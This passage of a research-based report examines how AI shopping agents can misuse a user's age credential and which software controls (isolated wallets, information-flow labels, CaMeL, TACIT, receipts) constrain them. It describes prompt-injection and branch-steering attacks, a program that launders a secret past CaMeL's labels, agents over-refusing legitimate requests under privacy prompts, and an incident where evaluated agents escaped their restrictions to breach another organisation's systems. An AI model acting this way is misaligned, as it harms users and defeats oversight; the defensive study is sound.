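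That share fell to 22.5% when a separate model removed sensitive details. The model wasn't given the task, so it deleted facts the recipient needed along with private ones.

Privacy prompts have sometimes made agents less useful. In AgentDAM, a privacy prompt with worked examples cut GPT-4o's leaks from 36% to 9% of tasks. But its success rate also fell, from 46% to 42%, mostly because agents refused legitimate requests. In CIMemories, models with privacy instructions tended to share everything or nothing.

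*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error with the help of 599 people, who judged whether agents' responses leaked sensitive information or omitted something useful. A privacy prompt reduced GPT-5.5's leaks from 23.3% to 14.5% of responses and barely changed its omissions. It reduced Claude Opus 4.7's leaks from 34.1% to 22.8% but raised its omissions from 10.8% to 16.5%. If Maya's agent left out her age, for example, the shop might cancel the order.

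### Training on privacy norms

Training can build the same caution into the model. Tamber and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses, a scoring system compares them, and training makes the better ones more likely. They tried different scoring systems on small models. The table shows the results for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, which has about four billion parameters, tested without a privacy prompt. A "clean" response neither leaks nor omits anything important.

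| Training | Leaks | Omissions | Clean responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Score by matching listed words (CI-RL) | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Score from a model trained on people's judgements | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Score from a model that reads people's comments on the same scenario | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

All three methods reduced leaks, but two did so partly by making the model say less. The best method gave the scoring model people's explanations of what was wrong with earlier responses to the same request. It cut leaks by almost half without increasing omissions, but two-thirds of the trained model's responses still had a problem. Under the same conditions, 63.2% of GPT-5.5's responses were clean.

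*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) found that having a model reason explicitly about privacy norms reduced leaks but made it modestly less helpful. Reinforcement learning then reduced leaks further while preserving or improving helpfulness.

People don't fully agree on what a model should learn. In Tamber and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators agreed 78.4% of the time on whether a response leaked. Training can teach an agent what most people would consider private, but Maya's permission is more specific. Many customers would be happy for an agent to accept a subscription that saves them money, but Maya wouldn't. The agent has to follow her instruction even where it differs from the usual preference.

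*Privacy Collapse* reports that fine-tuning, which is further training to adapt a model to a particular use, can stop the model from following privacy norms, even when the fine-tuning looks harmless. A company that fine-tunes a well-behaved model for shopping would have to test the model's privacy behaviour again.

### Two hundred errands

Small risks add up over an agent's tasks, as they do over Maya's approvals. If an agent misuses her credential in 0.5% of tasks, and each task is independent of the others, the chance of at least one misuse in 200 tasks (about four a week for a year) is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table shows the chance for other misuse rates.

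| Misuse rate per task | 10 tasks | 50 tasks | 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |

To keep Maya's risk of any misuse below 5% over 200 tasks, the agent must misuse the credential in no more than about one in 3,900 tasks. A test with a few hundred scenarios can't establish a rate that low. Even if an agent passed all 936 of Guo and colleagues' tasks, its true failure rate on such tasks could still be about 0.3%, which would give Maya a 45% chance of at least one misuse.

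The same arithmetic applies to rare attacks. If one errand in 1,000 led to a deceptive website and the agent fell for it 54% of the time, the chance of it being fooled at least once in 200 errands would be about 10%. At 93%, the chance would be about 17%.

However, real failures are not independent. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked in 32.5% of Guo and colleagues' tasks on the first run. If every run had carried the same independent risk, it would have leaked at least once in 86% of tasks over five runs, but it did so in only 46%, because the leaks were concentrated in certain tasks. A person with only simple errands could therefore go years without a misuse, while someone whose errands resemble the tasks that leaked repeatedly might have several in a month.

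### The four misuses

An agent should be able to recognise the wrong recipient fairly easily, since a gambling site, for example, has nothing to do with buying wine. But models vary widely. Goel and Gurevych tested only 24 scenarios with unsuitable recipients, and Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 12.5% of them while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in all of them. An attacker's page would also be more persuasive than an honest mistake.

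The agent is better placed than the wallet or the shop to notice when a credential is about to be used for the wrong task. It knows what Maya asked for and can see what it is about to order, so it can recognise that she didn't ask for a subscription without telling the shop about her errand. But if the agent has misread her request, it will compare the order with the wrong instruction and find no problem.

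The benchmarks most directly measure whether agents share more data than necessary, and many agents do poorly. Prompts and training help, particularly when the agent has to consider what the recipient needs. If the wallet releases only the over-18 flag, the agent's restraint matters mainly for information it has from other sources.

Keeping a remembered fact to its purpose depends most on the agent's conduct. CIMemories suggests that the risk of disclosure grows as the agent does more tasks with the same memory, even if it rarely reveals anything in a single task. The agent can also reveal a fact without stating it. Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* distinguishes explicit from implicit disclosures and includes those an agent makes through its behaviour, such as the links it clicks and the pages it visits. If Maya's agent goes straight to the adults-only section of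 an unfamiliar shop, the shop may guess her age group before the agent types anything.

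## What can software outside the model enforce and record?

Software outside the agent can provide some of Maya's protection, however the agent behaves. If the agent can't reach her private key, a separate program can apply fixed rules for when to prove her age, and nothing on a web page can change those rules. Other software can restrict where the agent sends the facts it remembers and record what the agent disclosed.

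### A wallet the model can't open

Subramanian and Sengupta propose a wallet that runs as a separate process, so the operating system keeps its memory apart from the agent's. The agent and the wallet exchange only typed messages, which have fixed fields and formats. If the fields hold a verifier's address, an attribute's name and a token, an agent that is following a planted instruction has no field for passing the attacker's argument to the wallet, and simple rules in the wallet wouldn't respond to the argument anyway.

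With such a wallet, Maya's purchase could go as follows:

1. The wine shop's checkout page sends a signed request for the over-18 flag, with a fresh random number.
2. The agent passes the request to the wallet, along with the token that contains Maya's limits.
3. The wallet checks the shop's signature and compares the recipient, the attribute and the date with her limits.
4. It confirms that the issuer hasn't revoked her credential, then signs a presentation addressed to the shop.
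5. It sends the presentation straight to the shop and tells the agent only that the check passed.

Direct delivery keeps the proof out of the text the model reads, where a later instruction might lead the model to copy it elsewhere.

Now suppose a planted instruction sends the agent to the gambling site. The site makes a genuine request for the same flag, but Maya's limits name a different recipient. The wallet refuses to create a proof, so there is none to steal or forward.

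Subramanian and Sengupta want all the wallet's refusals to be identical. If the wallet returned "not permitted" for one request and "no such credential" for another, an agent could discover which credentials Maya has, such as a disability card, by asking for each in turn. But with identical refusals, the agent can't tell whether a request failed because the credential had expired or because the recipient was forbidden, so the wallet would have to show Maya the reason on her own screen.

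An agent could still learn a lot about Maya through many permitted requests, so Subramanian and Sengupta suggest limiting how often it can make them or asking her to approve each presentation. An agent that can operate her screen could also open the wallet's settings and loosen the rules, so they would require her to confirm any change through a separate channel. Their paper is a proposal and includes no measurements.

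When an errand doesn't require the wallet, such as buying bread for Maya, it is safer still to give the agent no connection to it. Lee and Lee cite a test of software that filters the list of tools an agent receives. Agents made unauthorised calls at rates of 48.5% to 68.5% when only a prompt restricted them, and 4% to 37% when the prompt listed the permitted tools. They made none when the software removed the forbidden tools.

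Johansson and colleagues call the wallet software the presentation mediator. It is separate from the credential store, which only holds the files. A verifier must be able to confirm that it is dealing with the same mediator that received the credential from the issuer, so a copy of Maya's credential in somebody else's wallet would fail the check.

Their draft is less clear about who directs the mediator. It says the presenter controls the mediator, and in the main example the presenter chooses which credentials and attributes to show. If the presenter is Maya's agent, those choices belong to the party the rules are supposed to restrict. Her protection is then the separate requirement that she approve each proof. A wallet built for agents would need to let the agent start a request but let only Maya or her rules determine what to disclose.

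### Secure hardware and remote attestation

A separate process protects the key only if the agent can't break into it. Lee and Lee recount a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Agents under evaluation had no direct internet access but could use a server that supplied software packages. They used the server to communicate with each other, then exploited previously unknown flaws in it and in another organisation's systems to reach that organisation's production infrastructure. The test ran without the usual safeguards, but it shows that a capable agent could target a wallet on the same computer.

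Secure hardware stops an agent from copying the key, but the agent can still request a signature from the chip. Some processors can run the wallet's rules in an isolated area, so that nothing outside it can get a signature unless the request passes those rules.

Remote attestation lets a remote party check which program is running in that area. The party sends the chip a random number. The chip hashes the program it has loaded, then signs the hash and the number with a key that the manufacturer installed. The party then compares the hash with that of a wallet version it trusts. An issuer could do this before sending Maya a credential, and her phone could do it if her agent's provider hosted the wallet on its servers.

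Maya then has to trust several companies. The manufacturer must have protected its keys and designed the isolation properly. Researchers have broken such isolation before. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) mentions an attack on Intel's SGX technology that inferred secrets from patterns of memory use. Maya also has to trust the wallet's developer, because a hash identifies a program without showing that its rules are right. Whoever keeps the list of acceptable hashes gains power too, and could exclude a wallet that Maya had modified to be stricter.

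Attestation also can't show who tapped "approve", so a genuine wallet on genuine hardware must still require something the agent can't supply, such as Maya's fingerprint.

### Correct checks on mistaken requests

The wallet applies its rules to the request it receives, and the agent writes part of that request. If the agent fills in the field that states the task, it can enter "single bottle" for a subscription, just as it could choose the wrong purpose label. The wallet then checks the request correctly but issues a proof for the wrong task.

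Someone or something other than the agent therefore has to define the task beforehand. Maya can do it by approving limits on a screen the agent doesn't control. If the task is predictable, trusted code can do it, for example by creating a new permission each time a prescription is due. Lee and Lee propose a similar remedy for agents that write their own rules, in which an agent may draft a rule but only a person with authority can publish it.

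An agent can still reach a forbidden result through steps that the rules permit individually, a problem that Lee and Lee acknowledge but don't solve. Suppose Maya tires of approving errands and gives standing permission for single orders from the wine shop. If the agent orders one bottle every month, it has created a subscription, although each request passes. Lee and Lee think this is probably the most important threat they consider, since planning agents break goals into permitted steps. A wallet could count orders over time, but somebody would have to decide how many single orders amount to a subscription.

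### Labels on remembered facts

The wallet is not involved when the agent uses a fact it remembers. To restrict that use, software has to check the tools through which the agent sends information out.

Information-flow control does this with labels. The software attaches a label to each piece of data, gives anything derived from several pieces their combined label, and checks the label before the data leave. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system from Microsoft called FIDES that works this way. One kind of label lists who may read the data. If the agent combines two facts, x and y, only people who may read both can read the result:

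readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose Maya's over-18 flag has the label {Maya, wine shop} and her taste for Burgundy has the label {Maya, wine shop, restaurant}. A note that mentions both gets the label {Maya, wine shop}, so the software blocks the agent from sending it to the restaurant. The agent can still tell the restaurant about the Burgundy, provided it writes that message without having read the flag.

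That last condition is necessary because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a language model used. FIDES therefore gives the model's output the combined label of everything in the conversation. This catches paraphrases such as "she's old enough", which a search for the words "over 18" would miss. It also catches the inference from the accepted wine order, if the software has labelled the shop's confirmation.

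FIDES also labels data as trusted, such as Maya's instruction, or untrusted, such as a web page. Once the model has read an untrusted page, everything it proposes counts as untrusted, and the software can block consequential actions such as payments.

Simple implementations of these rules soon stop an agent from working. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes "label explosion", in which every item ends up with every label and the labels stop being useful. FIDES avoids some of this by hiding restricted data in variables. The model receives a name such as "confirmation_1" and can pass it to a tool without reading the contents. If it needs information about the contents, it can query a separate model that has no tools, and the software can limit the answer to yes or no. Such an answer is unlikely to contain an attacker's instructions, but it can still reveal that Maya is an adult.

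### CaMeL and a plan fixed in advance

CaMeL, another 2025 design, makes the agent settle its whole plan before it reads anything untrusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains that a "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a short program. A "quarantined" model, which can't call tools, reads web pages and emails and returns only values, such as a price. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before every tool call.

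In Maya's case, the program might search the wine shop, choose a red for at most 40 euros, request proof of age for that shop and place one order. Text planted on a web page could affect which wine the program chooses, but couldn't add a step that visits the gambling site.

The tracking has gaps. Garby and colleagues show that a program can copy a secret into an unlabelled variable. Their example concerns a bank balance, but the same pattern works for Maya's age:

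1. Set A and B to "yes".
2. If Maya is an adult, change A to "no".
3. If A is still "yes", change B to "no".
4. Send B.

B ends as "yes" if Maya is an adult and "no" if she isn't. CaMeL labels a variable when a secret condition causes it to change. If Maya is an adult, A changes and gets a label, but B stays the same and gets none. If she isn't, nothing happens in step 2, so A has no label to pass on to B. A model that has read only Maya's request has little reason to write such a program, but a malicious or manipulated model could.

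Garby and colleagues built their own system and supplied a machine-checked proof that its tracking covers every program in its language. Like most such guarantees, the proof does not cover what someone can learn from whether a program finishes.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that checks an agent's programs before they run. The agent writes its actions in a restricted form of the programming language Scala, and each secret sits in a "classified" wrapper. Code may process the contents, but the compiler rejects any program that could send them out. TACIT treats the agent's main model as a possible attacker and never shows it the secrets, so it cannot remember them. If the agent prints a secret, Maya sees the real value on her screen and the model receives a row of asterisks. The main model can send classified text to a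 separate trusted model, whose answers stay wrapped.

### What the protection costs

Most of the measurements come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with prompt injections. Costa and colleagues found that 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent built on GPT-4o and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies enabled. The table shows how many ordinary tasks each version completed without injections.

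| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of these failures are intentional, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how a prompt injection works. Others occurred because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a stronger model at the time, so current models would probably fail fewer tasks.

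CaMeL also uses more tokens than an undefended agent. On the median task, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks, it completed half as many with its policy checks on as with them off. Their own agent, with its checks on, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without checks, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

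The losses look smaller when compared with an agent that keeps asking for permission. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES that gives the model information about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. In tests with o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for PRUDENTIA.

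PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a source once. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email instead of approving ten separate actions. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer this shortcut for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. Maya would still have to approve each disclosure that her labels didn't allow.

TACIT had smaller drawbacks. Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models, using prompt injections and direct requests for secrets. No secret leaked when the wrapper was on. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 protected the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. On customer-service tasks, agents that wrote Scala did slightly better than agents that called tools in the usual way, which the researchers attribute to clearer feedback from the compiler. Before agents can use TACIT,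 someone has to write the protective library and describe each tool in Scala, though the general part is only about 1,000 lines.

These tests measure resistance to attacks within a single task. They don't check whether a fact from one errand turns up in the next, and a policy designed against attackers may not prevent that. Under PRUDENTIA's policies, the agent may send data to someone outside the list of readers if it made the decision without reading anything untrusted. Costa and colleagues reason that such a release can be assumed intentional. If Maya's agent misunderstood her, that assumption is wrong and the agent discloses the fact against her wishes. To prevent this, the software would have to enforce the list of readers even when the agent has read nothing untrusted, and ask Maya about exceptions.

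The software would also have to enforce the purpose limit itself. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), code intercepts and checks every outgoing call, even if someone has persuaded the model that a disclosure is routine. The paper criticises FIDES for leaving enforcement to the model, but Costa and colleagues describe FIDES as running a fixed check before each tool call.

### Choices and clicks

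FIDES controls only direct flows of data. Someone who can observe which tools an agent uses, and in what order, may still learn something from its choices. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter rule would block nearly every outside action after the agent had read a secret. TACIT doesn't prevent an agent from signalling a fact through timing. So labels can stop Maya's agent from telling another shop that she is an adult, but the shop can still infer it if the agent goes straight to the whisky.

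Labels are harder to use on websites, because they work best with tools that have a clear meaning, such as "send this message to this person". In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that look at a screen and click. They point out that a click has no fixed meaning, since the same action could log in, delete data or open a malicious site. If Maya's agent ticks an "I am over 18" box, the software registers a click at certain coordinates, with no labelled fact in it.

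Planning ahead is also harder when the agent works through a screen. The planner has to write steps for cookie notices, failed clicks and other events that may never happen, so the average plan had about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. It also remained vulnerable to what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, an advertisement can imitate a cookie notice, so that an agent following its plan to close the notice lands on the attacker's site.

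### Separate memories

A provider can keep a remembered fact out of later tasks instead of checking every use of it. The divisions the AEPD describes between activities, cases and users can be physical, fixed in software, or only a filter on searches. The filter is the easiest to get wrong.

If each errand had a separate store, Maya's agent would keep the result of her age check with the wine order. The provider's software would delete or seal that store after delivery, so the next task would start without the result. The AEPD notes that switching memory off is different from prompting the agent to disregard what it has stored. A prompt leaves the result in the model's input, where it can still influence the output.

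Maya loses some convenience. If she mentioned on a restaurant errand that sulphites give her asthma, the agent won't have this information when it chooses her wine. If she corrects her address in one store, the old one may survive in another, against the AEPD's advice to keep stored information consistent and up to date. She also loses some privacy, because an agent that can't store her age has to request a new proof for each order. More services then handle her credential, and she has more requests to approve.

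As a compromise, a provider could let Maya choose what goes into a shared store, such as her address and allergies, but keep the results of credential checks out. The software would also have to control the summaries that agents write to save space, because a summary of the wine errand could put "Maya is an adult" into the shared store.

### Receipts for presentations

Software outside the model can also record what it allowed, as the EU wallet's dashboard does. For each presentation, a wallet could add the identifier of Maya's token and a hash of the shop's signed order, then sign the entry and link it to the one before:

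hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Here H is a hash function. If someone later alters or deletes an entry, the hashes from that point on no longer match. The wallet's operator could recompute the whole chain, so someone else needs a copy of a recent hash. Maya could email herself one each week.

She can see from the entries whom to contact. If the gambling site is among them, she can ask it to erase the flag and use the token's identifier to find which permission to revoke. If the shop claims that she proved her age for a subscription, she can check the hash of the order to see whether the proof was for the bottle. The receipt can't show why the agent asked, but it limits what anyone can plausibly claim. Refusals are worth recording too, because a refused request from the gambling site leaks nothing but suggests that the agent has misread its task or encountered a prompt injection.

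When several agents share a task, the record also has to show who delegated what. OAuth's token-exchange specification, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, lets a token name the acting agent and, nested inside, the agents that acted before it. Services are not supposed to use the earlier names to decide on access. Subramanian and Sengupta draw on a newer draft, the Agent Authorization Profile, whose tokens include a verifiable trail of grants. They add that agents working at the same time produce parallel sequences of events, so an investigator can't expect a single timeline.

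Tracing delegation can conflict with unlinkability. Johansson and colleagues require that verifiers be unable to work out a person's dealings with other verifiers, even by comparing records. If each shop receives a trail that names the same agent and user, the shops can compare trails and work out that user's dealings with the others. The wallet could keep the full trail and give each shop only the part it needs to check.

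### When the log becomes surveillance

A complete set of receipts would show every bar, pharmacy and dating site where Maya had proved something about herself. The AEPD calls activity logs a "shadow memory" and warns that they can turn into "hyper-surveillance". It still recommends logging, because records let people audit an agent and deter abuse, but it is concerned about logs that hold more about users than privacy and security require.

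The AEPD is particularly worried about components that many tasks share. A language model that serves all of an organisation's agents may log every prompt and answer, and so collect data about people from unrelated activities. The risk grows if an outside company runs the model. The AEPD also warns that someone might use the logs for another purpose, such as adjusting language models. If the logs were kept to show that an agent stayed within its purpose, reusing them this way would itself violate purpose limitation.

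It suggests a "no log" policy for shared components. The model's operator would record the source and type of each request, but not its content. Each processing activity would keep its own content log under the controller's rules, with pseudonyms in place of names and a deletion date.

A stricter design would keep the full entries only on Maya's phone. The provider would store a salted hash of each entry, which reveals nothing by itself. In a dispute, Maya could show one entry and its salt, and the provider's hash would confirm that she hadn't changed it. But if she lost her phone without a backup, she would lose her evidence. The provider also couldn't tell if the same web page had fooled a thousand customers' agents. And anyone who could unlock her phone, such as a controlling partner, could read the whole history.

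None of these receipts would include the remembered fact. To trace it, the software would have to record what the agent read and how that affected its later actions. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes records that connect each source of data to the actions it influenced. The AEPD's advice on traceability covers the information in an agent's reasoning steps, the sources it consulted and the services it used. Logs this detailed are the most likely to reveal the misuse of a remembered fact, but they are also the most intrusive to keep.

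### The four misuses

The table assumes that the agent can't reach the key and that Maya approved her limits before the errand began.

| Misuse | Wallet with fixed rules | Labels on data | Receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recipient | Stopped | Stops the agent from sending the fact in a message | Show the refused request |
| Wrong task | Stopped if the wallet checks the order and the shop keeps to it | Not stopped, because the shop may read the flag | Show which order the proof belonged to |
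| Excess data | Stopped for attributes in the credential | Stopped for labelled data from other sources, such as emails | Show the attributes released |
| Remembered fact | Not stopped | Stops direct disclosure, but not clicks or revealing choices | Show nothing |

Software could prevent the subscription by restricting the action instead of the data, if the shop offered agents separate functions for single orders and subscriptions. Maya's wallet or agent software could then remove the subscription function before the errand started. On an ordinary website, both kinds of order may end with a click on the same "Buy now" button, which would leave no separate function to remove.
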